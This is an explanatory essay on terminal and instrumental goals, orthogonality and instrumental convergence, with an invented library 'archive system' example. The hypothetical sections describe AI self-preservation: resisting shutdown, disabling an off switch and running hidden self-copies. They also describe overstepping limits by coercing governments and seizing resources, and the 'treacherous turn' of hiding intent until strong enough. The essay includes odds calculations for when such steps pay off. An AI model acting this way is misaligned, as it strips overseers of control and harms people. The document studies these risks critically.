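# Terminal and Instrumental Goals in AI: How a Narrow Objective Can Lead to Large-Scale Actions

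## What is the difference between a terminal goal and an instrumental goal?

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because the agent expects it to help achieve another goal. An agent here is any system that chooses actions according to their expected effect on its goals, including people, firms and some computer programs. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of plastic, which humanity makes because it is useful. People want fun, by contrast, for its own sake. Many writers say "final goal" or "terminal value" instead of "terminal goal".

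Philosophers have long argued about which goals are terminal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a hedonist, who may treat happiness as a terminal goal, and a deontologist, who may give the highest priority to following a moral law. AI safety researchers mostly set that argument aside. They use the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals to work out what a capable AI system would do to reach its goal, especially how a modest-sounding objective could lead it to act on a scale its designers never intended.

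*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a 2007 essay by the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an everyday example. A person wants chocolate, which the supermarket sells. Getting there requires driving, and driving requires the car keys, so the person puts the keys in a pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. The person takes the keys back out and orders a chocolate pizza by phone instead. Carrying the keys, getting into the car and driving were all instrumental goals, and the person dropped them when they would no longer lead to chocolate, but still wanted the chocolate.

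A goal can also be in the middle of such a chain. *Terminal Value*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, describes a student who wants good grades only to get a job. The job is terminal relative to the grades, though the student presumably wants it for another reason, such as an income. When discussing AI, the entry uses "terminal" only for goals at the top of the system's own hierarchy.

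### A decision system in four parts

The plain-English definition runs into trouble quickly. Saving a sister's life looks like a terminal goal if anything does. Yet most people would not save her if doing so caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, which seems to make even this goal depend on its consequences. Yudkowsky's way out is to stop relying on English and describe a very simple decision system. In his case the sister has pneumonia, and the system has four parts:

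- **Outcomes:** she lives, or she dies.
- **Actions:** give her penicillin, or withhold it.
- **A utility function,** which gives each outcome a number: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies.
- **Conditional probabilities,** which give the chance of each outcome for each action: she lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not.

To find the expected utility of an action, the system multiplies the utility of each outcome by the chance of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

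$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the system gives the penicillin. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, as this one does, is a maximiser.

The utility function includes the terminal goal but not penicillin, which matters only because it changes the probabilities of outcomes. An outcome is a whole future, so in the black hole example, "she recovers and then the Earth disappears" is one outcome with its own very low utility. Her survival can still add to the utility of every future that contains it.

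Suppose her brother, who has to decide, learns that she has a severe allergy and that penicillin would cut her chance of survival to 0.1. Treatment now scores 0.1 against 0.3 for no treatment, so he chooses no treatment, although the utilities are still 1 and 0. Evidence can change an agent's instrumental goals in this way, but not its terminal ones. Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in politics, where two people who disagree about banning guns may both want less crime and differ only about what a ban would do.

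Utility applies to outcomes and expected utility to actions, but people confuse the two in ordinary speech. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who thinks everyone is selfish and claims that a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck did it because she valued that choice. She did rate that action highest, as a maximiser does with any action it picks. But she wanted a future in which her son was alive, and a utility function can score that future directly, without reference to anyone's feelings.

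Strictly speaking, this bare system has no instrumental goals, because each action leads directly to an outcome. Instrumental goals appear once the system has to plan. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so no planner can score them all. If some state B usually leads to C, however B came about, a planner that wants C can look for a way to reach B first and work out the action that gets there. Yudkowsky holds that instrumental value is only a way to reduce computation, and that a planner should discard it wherever B stops leading to C. For example, getting into the car is normally a good step towards reaching the supermarket, but not if a person gets in by ripping the door off with a steam shovel, because the damaged car is unlikely to get them there.

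An agent can therefore pursue a means without valuing it separately. Yudkowsky points out that people open car doors without having a terminal goal of opening car doors. He is replying to the claim that a creature that cared only about passing on its genes would starve unless it also had a terminal goal of eating.

A means also has to be worth its downsides. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) builds this into its definition of instrumental value, which compares two courses of action that start from the same history and differ only in the next step. The comparison is between their expected results, including downsides, under the same model of the world. Showing that more money would help an agent therefore doesn't show that the agent has reason to seek it, because seeking money has to be better than whatever else the agent could do instead. Likewise, an argument that a modest goal gives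 an agent reason to take a drastic step has to show that the step is better than the alternatives.

### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. It has a similar distinction between reward and value. The reward scores a state for what it is worth in itself, while the state's value also counts the reward that the system can expect to follow from it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) match reward to terminal goals and trace the worth of instrumental goals to value.

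Their example is Alice, who chooses between ice cream and vegetables. Suppose she dislikes vegetables but wants to be healthy. We can split the case into two steps, what she eats today and how she feels tomorrow, and give each made-up numbers.

| Choice | Reward today | Reward tomorrow | Value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Vegetables | −1 | 10 | 9 |

If Alice considered only today's reward, she would take the ice cream. Over both steps, though, the vegetables are worth 9 points and the ice cream is worth 2. If she then learned that vegetables did nothing for her health, good health would still be worth 10 points to her, but the value of the vegetables would drop to −1, just as the allergy lowered the value of penicillin.

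The sum of rewards is easy to calculate for two steps, but it can be infinite in a task that never ends. Marklund and colleagues therefore use the highest average reward that any strategy could earn over the long run as a baseline. They define a state's value as the total amount by which the rewards that follow it can be expected to exceed or fall short of that baseline.

Someone watching Alice can't see any of these numbers, only that she took the vegetables. She would do the same if she loved the taste. An AI assistant that wrongly guessed that she loved the taste would keep cooking her vegetables when a healthier ice cream would have suited her better.

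### The orthogonality thesis

Neither the formula for expected utility nor the definition of value limits what can earn a high score. Put the 1 next to "she dies" and the same arithmetic recommends withholding the penicillin. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general idea a name, the orthogonality thesis: "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which leaves out wisdom and good character. A highly intelligent system could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible. He allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent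 for long. (The paper's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means.)

The thesis is about which agents are possible and implies nothing about which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent any goal one likes. Elsewhere in the paper, he makes a separate, one-sentence claim about engineering, that a goal like making paperclips would be easier to build in than human-like values.

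*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay written for the effective altruism community, argues that readers of the orthogonality thesis mistake "possible" for "probable", partly because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In an informal poll by its author, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a version with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The polls are too small, and their results too dependent on wording, to show how common the mistake is, but the essay is right to object to it. If most developers want systems that get along with humans, and such systems turn out to be no harder to make than others, friendly goals could be the norm among intelligent machines and the thesis would still be true.

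In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky also treats the thesis as claiming that there is at least one possible agent that pursues the goal in question, though particular architectures may be badly suited to particular goals. He also describes a stronger form, in which pursuing a goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. He tests this by imagining aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble planning for that, so a machine that wanted paperclips without being paid should have none either.

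Müller and Cannon, two critics of the standard argument for AI risk, object that a machine better than humans in every domain would also be better at ethics, and would see that its goal of making paperclips was bad. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine needs some standard by which to judge its goals. While it is still reconsidering, that standard is the number of paperclips, and changing its goal would nearly always lead to fewer of them. He grants some odd exceptions. For example, if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maximiser changed its goal, changing it would lead to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) also offers counterexamples that depend on the agent's surroundings.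 These count against the claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal works in every environment, but not against the weaker claim that almost any pairing works in some environment.

Häggström's reply looks sound for a strict maximiser, but it depends on the machine having one fixed standard, and researchers dispute whether trained systems have one.

More recently, Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from human writing and, he argues, absorb human values along with the facts, so a plan to turn people into paperclips would never come up as a plausible answer. If he is right, there is reason to doubt Bostrom's remark about which goals are easier to build in, at least for systems trained this way. His argument does not refute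 the existence claim, since language models are only one kind of design.

Heylighen also argues more broadly that a pure maximiser is physically impossible, and that any workable intelligence needs a broad set of values to tell it what is relevant. His reason is that a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible forms, more than any computer could score. The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky's planner uses shortcuts to avoid scoring every option. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek mention a simple chess program that tries to hold the most valuable pieces three turns ahead. There are far too many possible games to search, so the program relies on this shortcut, which serves only the goal of winning.

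### Four things people call "the goal"

People use "the goal" of an AI system to mean at least four different things: what its designers intend, what they specify in words or code, what earns a high score during training, and what the system pursues once it is running. Arguments about AI go wrong when people swap one of these meanings for another. The specified objective, for example, may differ from what the designers intended.

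Marklund and colleagues study what happens when the goal specified for a system differs from the intended one. They distinguish the reward function that expresses what a human ultimately wants from the proxy that the system actually optimises. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes a further mismatch that can arise from training, called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps the abilities it showed in training but pursues something other than the training reward. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek define an AI system's terminal value as what the system itself ultimately pursues, explicitly excluding the purpose its makers had in building it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that a goal may not be explicitly stated anywhere, in which case observers have to infer it from behaviour.

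In an example invented for this report, a national library builds an AI system, the "archive system", and tells it to preserve cultural knowledge. The library wants people a century from now to still be able to read and argue over what earlier generations made. The goal it specifies is to maximize the number of distinct works with at least one intact copy, which it can count. In training, an automatic checker gives a point for each file that matches its stored fingerprint, so a scan too blurred to read scores as well as a clear one. The system might end up pursuing what the library wants, the number of works with intact copies, the checker's points, or something else that went along with them in training, such as keeping its own storage from changing. On an ordinary day, any of these goals would lead it to copy books and check the copies, so a librarian watching it work could not tell which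 one it was pursuing.

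## How could an order to preserve cultural knowledge lead to sweeping actions?

Suppose the archive system is a maximiser pursuing the goal that the library specified. In the simplest case, it has only one work to preserve, say the sole recording of a song in a dying language. Its utility function assigns 1 to any future in which at least one intact copy exists a hundred years from now, and 0 to any other future. The expected utility of an action is then the probability that an intact copy exists at that time, so the system picks the action that makes this most likely.

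Copies can fail in two ways. A disk breaks or a shelf floods, which destroys one copy and leaves the others alone. Call the chance of this over the century p, and set it at 0.1 for each copy. Or something destroys every copy at once. Call that chance q, and set it at 0.01. (Both numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.) Total loss happens if the shared disaster strikes, or if it doesn't and all n copies fail separately:

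$$L(n) = q + (1-q)\,p^{n}$$

With one copy, this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109, or 10.9%. The table compares two things the system could do next by how many percentage points of risk each would remove.

| Copies so far | Chance of total loss | Saved by one more copy | Saved by halving q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 8.91 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.099% | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The second copy reduces the chance of total loss about twenty times as much as halving the shared risk q would, and the third copy still reduces it more. But a fourth copy reduces it by only about 0.09 percentage points, while halving q reduces it by about 0.5. Adding copies shrinks pⁿ towards zero without changing q, so even a million extra copies would together remove less than a tenth of a point, and the chance of total loss would still be 1%.

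So the remaining gain lies in addressing the causes of the shared disaster. If all the copies sit on one flood plain, the system can move some of them, and if they all run on the same faulty software, it can fix the fault. Librarians already do this without controversy. Other causes are harder to avoid: a war that reaches every site, a government that cuts the budget for all of them, or operators who switch the system off while the copies still depend on it for repairs. Suppose war accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the 1% risk, budget cuts for 0.3 and being switched off for 0.2. Removing even the smallest of these, the risk of being switched off, would lower the total by 0.2 points, more than twice as much as the fourth copy does.

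In this calculation, a finance minister and a leaking roof are both sources of risk. The first steps would probably look reasonable. The system might write the minister a memo on storage costs, then propose an endowment that no later government could cut. It could then manage the endowment itself, fund candidates who favour the library, and run hidden copies of itself on rented computers in case the operators try to shut it down. With enough power, it could end the risk of war by taking control of the states that might fight one. Each step lowers q further, and the utility function includes no penalty for any of them.

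Half a percentage point amounts to more works as the collection grows. For a library of 100 million works, each kept in three copies, adding a fourth copy of everything saves about 89,000 works in expectation, while halving q saves about 500,000.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that stories like this assume a human motive. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading-group guide, quotes his complaint that they "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" and that being smart is different from wanting something. He is right that intelligence alone doesn't make a system want to dominate anyone, but the derivation doesn't assume that the archive system wants this. The system interferes with governments because they affect whether the recording survives, and it would stop if they no longer affected q. (Many other goals would lead to much the same steps, but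 that is a separate argument.)

### Four ways to word the order

The drastic act that a maximiser would favour depends on how the library words its order. For example, a small culture might have produced 100 works, of which 90 survive and 10 are lost. Someone then creates one more.

| Wording | Score if the new work survives | Score if it disappears | Drastic act it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise works stored | 90 → 91 | stays at 90 | collect and store without limit |
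| Maximise the share of works preserved | 90% → 90.1% | 90% → 89.1% | discourage new, fragile works |
| Minimise works lost | stays at 10 | 10 → 11 | prevent new works |
| Keep traditions practised | no direct effect | no direct effect | compel people to practise |

The first wording is closest to the goal the library specified, a count of distinct works with an intact copy. That goal has no natural end. Once the system has scanned every book and recording in existence, it can raise the count only by finding or making more works, and a machine can write new ones very easily. Distinct but worthless poems would count as much as the song in the dying language. They would also need storage, which takes land and electricity that people use for other things.

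A director of the library might notice this and ask the system to maximize the percentage of works preserved instead of the total number. Mass-produced poems would still help a little, since each one that survives raises the percentage slightly. But an improvised play, or a poem recited once and never written down, would now lower the score. The system therefore has a reason to steer artists towards durable formats and to hinder those who refuse.

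The order to minimise losses is arguably the worst of the four, though it sounds the most cautious. A well-kept new work can improve the share of works preserved, but it can never reduce the number lost, and it might be lost itself. Even with three copies of each work, the risk of loss is 1.1%, so a million new works a year would add about 11,000 expected losses. The surest way to carry out the order is therefore to stop people from writing, painting or composing anything.

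The fourth wording no longer concerns files. Suppose a style of weaving has twelve practitioners left, and their children would prefer other jobs. Recordings don't help, because the order is to keep people weaving. The system could pay the children well, and that might work for a while, but people who can leave sometimes do, so forcing them to stay is more reliable. If the library adds that the weavers must be willing, the system could arrange the children's schooling so that they never think of living any other way.

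None of these wordings mentions the future readers for whom the library wanted the works kept.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Wishes that come true in the wrong way are an old theme. *Superintelligence 12* mentions genies and King Midas, and says that *With Folded Hands* had applied the idea to AI by 1947. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, described a case similar to the archive example. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports his suggestion that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The goal has nothing to do with those resources, and a single proof would satisfy it.

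In his own writing, Minsky (1984) described the danger more generally. He expected computing to move towards languages for "expressing intentions", in which users say what they want and leave the method to the machine. He warned that it is always dangerous to give up the responsibility of "understanding exactly how our wishes will be realized". He argued that the wider the range of methods we leave open to a servant, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. In the archive example, a scanner that can only copy files can do little harm when ordered to minimise losses, but the risk grows when the same order goes to a system that can also influence a budget.

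The paperclip maximiser is better known. Bostrom introduces it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as a superintelligence whose sole, completely arbitrary goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". A few pages later he returns to it as a possible result of a mistake by well-meaning programmers. The machine transforms first the Earth and then growing portions of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". Popular versions usually have it turning people into paperclips, but in the original it turns the planet into factories for making paperclips, and the paper doesn't describe it as hostile to anyone.

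The next sentence of that paper is less famous but more relevant to the archive system. Bostrom worries that a superintelligence might bring about a state of affairs that we would now judge desirable, but in which "things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost". Such a loss would be harder to recognize than a planet of paperclip factories. If every old song were safe and every village still wove, people could believe for quite a long time that the outcome was good, even if nobody was free to write a new song.

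Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, explains that people who use the phrase mean a system could seek to maximise something that differs from human preferences, though not necessarily a goal as easy to understand or as stupid as making paperclips. In their view, the harm would come from the instrumental goals the system adopted along the way. The archive example makes this easier to see, because most people do care about preserving culture.

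In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted such cases into categories, two of which matter here. He calls the first perverse instantiation. Wolf-Brenner reports his definition in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* as an AI system meeting the terms of its final goal in a way that goes against its programmers' intentions. Bostrom's example is a system with the goal of making people smile. It could tell jokes, but paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin is more efficient. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with faces directly, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls the facial muscles.

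Bostrom accepts that such a clever machine might know what its programmers meant, but he says it "will care about what we meant only instrumentally" (quoted in the philosopher John Danaher's commentary on the chapter, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies). The archive system could know that the library never meant to stop people writing novels. If its goal is to minimise works lost, that knowledge is useful to it mainly for predicting when the librarians will object.

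Wolf-Brenner objects that the definition leaves "intention" vague. People use AI because it finds solutions they haven't thought of, and they can't have intended those solutions. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, it played a move that surprised its creators and that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. Agents trained to play hide and seek learned to surf on crates over the walls of their opponents' shelters. If perverse instantiation means reaching a goal in a way the designers did not intend, both of these seem to qualify. Wolf-Brenner suggests checking whether people are confusing "unintended" with "unanticipated".

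The objection is fair, and the archive example suggests a partial fix. Suppose the system stores a copy of everything in a disused salt mine that no librarian had thought of. The library would be delighted by that plan but horrified by the plan to stop people writing. The test should therefore be whether the library would reject a plan after seeing it in full, rather than whether it foresaw the plan. This is still imprecise, since people can disagree about a plan and a persuasive system could talk them into one, but it correctly treats AlphaGo's move as acceptable.

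Bostrom's other category, infrastructure profusion, covers systems that build a hugely disproportionate apparatus to serve a simple goal. In his version of Minsky's case, the machine turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines infrastructure profusion as involving large parts of the accessible universe and impeding humanity's long-term potential, so a wasteful warehouse the size of a city would not count. Danaher treats infrastructure profusion as a special case of perverse instantiation. In the archive example, the first wording leads most directly to infrastructure profusion, while preventing new works is a perverse instantiation that doesn't need much hardware.

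In his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will", Bostrom argues that an advanced system could use surplus resources to build backups and "perimeter defenses", and that such projects could consume far more than one planet's worth of material. Even a system that cared only about what happened in one small region of space could use outside resources to protect that region. As improving technology made resources easier to acquire, the system could keep building indefinitely, even though each new layer of protection added very little. Similarly, a system whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made them correctly, so it keeps testing them and acquires more resources for the tests. An archive system could keep checking its copies in the same way.

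### Where the derivation can fail

The argument that an AI told to preserve a recording of a song could end up controlling governments depends on at least five assumptions, each supporting a different step. One is that the AI would have the power to take control of any resource on Earth. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a published map of the book's argument, lists this as a separate premise alongside the theses about goals.

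This reasoning applies only if the system is a maximiser. If the library had asked only for a 98% chance that the recording survives, two copies would have met the order, and the system would not have needed the comparison with q. Goals with a stopping point have their own problems, as the example of the 32 paperclips suggests, but they don't make every gain, however small, worth pursuing.

The system must also value outcomes far into the future. If the shared risk of 1% is spread evenly over the century, a system that counted only the coming year would face a risk of about 0.01%. Winning influence over a government takes years, so the system would spend effort within that year, but nearly all the benefit would come later. *Superintelligence 12* notes that a short horizon, or a goal that is easy to achieve, should make large investments in infrastructure less attractive. Giving the future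 less weight may not be enough to prevent expansion. Bostrom grants that a very high discount rate can discourage investment, but he points out that a system with a steady discount rate gives less weight to the resources that future expansion would use as well as to its gains, so it may never reach a date after which expansion stops being worthwhile.

A system that copies itself to protect its goal may lose that goal over time. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, considers paperclip machines that copy themselves over a very long time. Some would put slightly more energy into copying and slightly less into making paperclips, and without a central authority to enforce the goal, those machines would come to dominate. An archive system that scattered hidden copies of itself around the world would face the same risk. After enough generations, the copies might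 be excellent at surviving but put little effort into preserving songs. The system could assign some copies to police the others, but it would then depend on those copies keeping the original goal.

Wide powers matter because drastic steps can backfire. Suppose the system considers disabling its off switch. If it succeeds, the chance of total loss falls from 1.099% to about 0.9%. If the operators catch it, they scrap the system and keep a single copy on a shelf, which raises the chance to 10.9%. The attempt would therefore lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points or raise it by 9.8, so it is worthwhile only if it is at least 98% likely to succeed. A weak system, or one with watchful operators, would leave the switch alone. Bostrom likewise says that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology for it or that compete with others of similar strength.

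This is less reassuring than it looks, because the restraint depends on the odds, which change as a system becomes more capable. In Bostrom's 2012 paper, a system that calculates digits of pi cooperates with people while that yields the most digits, and acts against them as soon as it expects more digits without them. He later called such a reversal a "treacherous turn". Danaher replies that assumptions of this kind seriously limit what anyone can know. If a dangerous system would behave well while it was weak, then watching a system behave well tells us much less about it. He doesn't reject the argument, but he admits he doesn't know what to make of such remote possibilities or what standard of plausibility they should meet.

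The weakest assumption here seems to be that the system has no easier way to reduce the risk. Extra copies looked useless in the table only because in the formula one disaster can destroy them all. Suppose the library seals one more copy in a vault that needs no electricity, budget or operator, and suppose the vault fails with the usual probability of 0.1 but independently of everything else. Everything is then lost only if the vault fails too, so the chance of total loss falls from 1.099% to about 0.11%. That saves 0.99 percentage points, about twice as much as halving q, and it threatens nobody. With the vault in place, halving q would save only about 0.05 points more. No vault is perfectly independent. A regime determined to erase a culture might dig it up, and a sealed recording is of little use if nobody is left who understands the language. Still, much of the pressure towards control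 in this example came from assuming that every copy shares the same fate.

Finally, the derivation needs a utility function that ignores side effects, meaning changes in the world that the objective does not count. For the single recording, survival is worth 1 and halving q adds 0.005. If the utility function subtracted 0.01 for coercing a government, the system would not do it. With the vault in place, a penalty of 0.001 would be enough. A fairly small penalty on the right harm can therefore block the drastic step, but it has to be on the same scale as the goal. For 100 million works at one point each, halving q adds about half a million points, so a penalty of 0.01 would be negligible. The library would also have to anticipate the harm, since a penalty for coercing governments would not protect the novelists.

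### "Passing the Torch"

People can reason in a similar way without a machine prompting them. *Passing The Torch*, an August 2025 essay that circulates in summary form, argues that "fragile disciplines" such as pure mathematics, cosmology, philosophy and archaeology depend on surplus wealth, curiosity and supportive institutions, which have rarely lasted long. If preserving and extending these disciplines is the highest value, the essay argues, then dominance by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of intellectual work) may be preferable to human continuity. It reasons that such machines could keep knowledge in many separate places and extend it further than humans can, with endless patience and no interruption from politics or economics.

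Most of this restates the archive system's reasoning. Keeping knowledge in many places addresses p. Freedom from politics and economics addresses q, and the essay achieves this freedom by taking decisions away from the people who now make them. Unlike the system, the essay states its premise openly and treats its conclusion as conditional on that premise. It describes the choice as a trade-off between preserving knowledge and keeping humans central, and calls on readers to be explicit about which they value.

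The choice is fairly easy for the library, since its purpose was to have people read the works and argue over them. Someone who loves mathematics for its own sake might find it harder, and the essay is useful because it makes that person say how much human life they would give up for mathematics. The claim about politics and economics is weaker. Machines need electricity and chips, which somebody has to supply and rivals can fight over, so handing the disciplines to AI would replace some shared risks with others. The essay would need to show that the new q is smaller than the old one.

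## Why would very different goals recommend the same means?

The archive system has reason to stop its operators from switching it off, because once it is off it can't repair its copies. A chess program has the same reason, because once it is off it can't win games. Neither system needs to value its own existence to have this reason. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different terminal goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. If the thesis is right, people could predict part of what a capable AI system will do without knowing its terminal goal. The prediction is uncomfortable because these shared goals are usually thought to include staying switched on and acquiring resources that people also need.

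### The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A goal-seeking system would study and improve its own workings, and in the process it would clarify its goals and come to represent them as a utility function. Omohundro expected almost all such systems to protect that function from modification and whatever measures their success from corruption. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

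Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. He says his nine-year-old nephew could understand this argument and explain it to friends, but some people at his lectures angrily disputed it. An earlier post on his website Self-Aware Systems, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), extends the example. If a chess robot expects its roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, and a utility function that counts only chess gives no negative weight to murder.

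That last step leaves out the risk of failure. A robot that attacks its owner and fails will probably never play chess again, so, as with the archive system's off switch, attacking serves the robot's goal only if it is likely enough to succeed.

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom calls a means convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to reach its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means. He avoids calling them "drives" because the word suggests an urge. Filing a tax return helps people with many different goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to file one. He discusses five convergent means and allows exceptions to each.

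Self-preservation helps any agent whose goal extends into the future, since the agent can usually do more for the goal if it still exists. But software can copy itself, and an agent with an exact duplicate loses little when one copy disappears, so the survival of any particular copy may not matter to it.

Bostrom considers keeping the same final goals more fundamental than survival for software agents. If a paperclip maximiser became a staple maximiser, its hardware would survive but the world would contain fewer paperclips. Still, an agent may sometimes have reason to change its final goals. An agent that nobody trusts might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others verify the change, so that they will make deals with it. It might also change its goals to satisfy others who care what those goals are, or because it has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent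 motivated by compassion. It might drop part of its utility function if storing that part would use more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

Self-improvement is useful because better reasoning and more information generally lead to better decisions. However, an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and learning takes time and storage. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

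Better technology lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs, but the agent has to develop the technology and learn to use it. Whether a technology is better also depends on whose goals it serves. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons. Even an agent that ruled the world might avoid inventing something that would help rebels.

Resources are useful for building almost anything. In Bostrom's most extreme case, an agent needs to launch only one self-replicating spacecraft, whose descendants gradually colonise much of the observable universe. But an agent that arrives after its rivals may find no resources left. Bostrom admits that the possibility of other powerful agents complicates his whole list of instrumental goals in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

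### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to do from what would help it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He writes that being a billionaire might help him reach his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he might fail and he values the time it would take more than the money.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people often run together:

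- **Usefulness:** the means would raise the chance of reaching a wide range of goals.
- **Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue the means.
- **Catastrophic pursuit:** they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad finds money useful and works to earn some. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

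Omohundro and Bostrom give good reasons to think that the same means are useful for very different goals. Their arguments also give reason to expect an AI to pursue those means, but only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which isn't so in most of the exceptions above.

Some defenders answer that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources and technology so easily that the drawbacks would rarely stop it. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. Gallow is right if the agent might dislike taking resources. But if it cares only about paperclips, the drawback of acquiring a factory is the paperclips it gives up in the meantime, and a more skilled agent tends to give up fewer.

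Even usefulness is less precise than it looks. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One natural account is that a means promotes a goal by making success more probable, but this requires a baseline for comparison. A loan may improve a shopkeeper's chances compared with doing nothing but worsen them compared with selling the shop. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and argues that neither supports the dangerous version of convergence.

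### Taking what the goal does not count

In a formal model, assumptions about resource use must be explicit. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides a model universe into regions. At each step, an agent assigns resources to regions and acts in them, and some actions produce more resources than they use. The agent's utility is the sum of its scores for the regions' final states, and it always picks the strategy that maximizes this utility.

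Suppose the state of some region makes no difference to the agent's score. If the agent can collect resources there without any permanent loss, and using them elsewhere would give it a better result than it could otherwise reach, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. This is because a strategy that collected nothing there could do no better than the best result available without those resources, which is worse than what the agent could achieve with them.

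An AI may take resources from a region even if it cares a little about what happens there. Suppose the region's best and worst possible states differ by 5 points by the AI's measure, and the region's resources would add 8 points elsewhere. Then every optimal strategy takes some of those resources. If they would add only 3 points, the theorem no longer applies.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, which destroys the bit, or spend one unit to flip another bit. It maximises the number of 1s, weighted by region. If one region has a weight of zero, the agent burns all its bits or all but one, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip. If the region has a positive weight, the agent still interferes with it, because whenever two 0s remain there, it can burn one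 and use the energy to turn the other into a 1. Anyone living in the region with their own preferences about its pattern of bits would probably be disappointed in both cases.

Some writers argued that powerful AI systems would trade with people, or ignore Earth because space has more to offer. In the model, the agent trades only while it gains more from trade than from force. It can also take Earth's resources as well as the richer ones elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, so someone who expects an indifferent agent to leave Earth alone has to show that collecting this energy would use more resources than it would provide.

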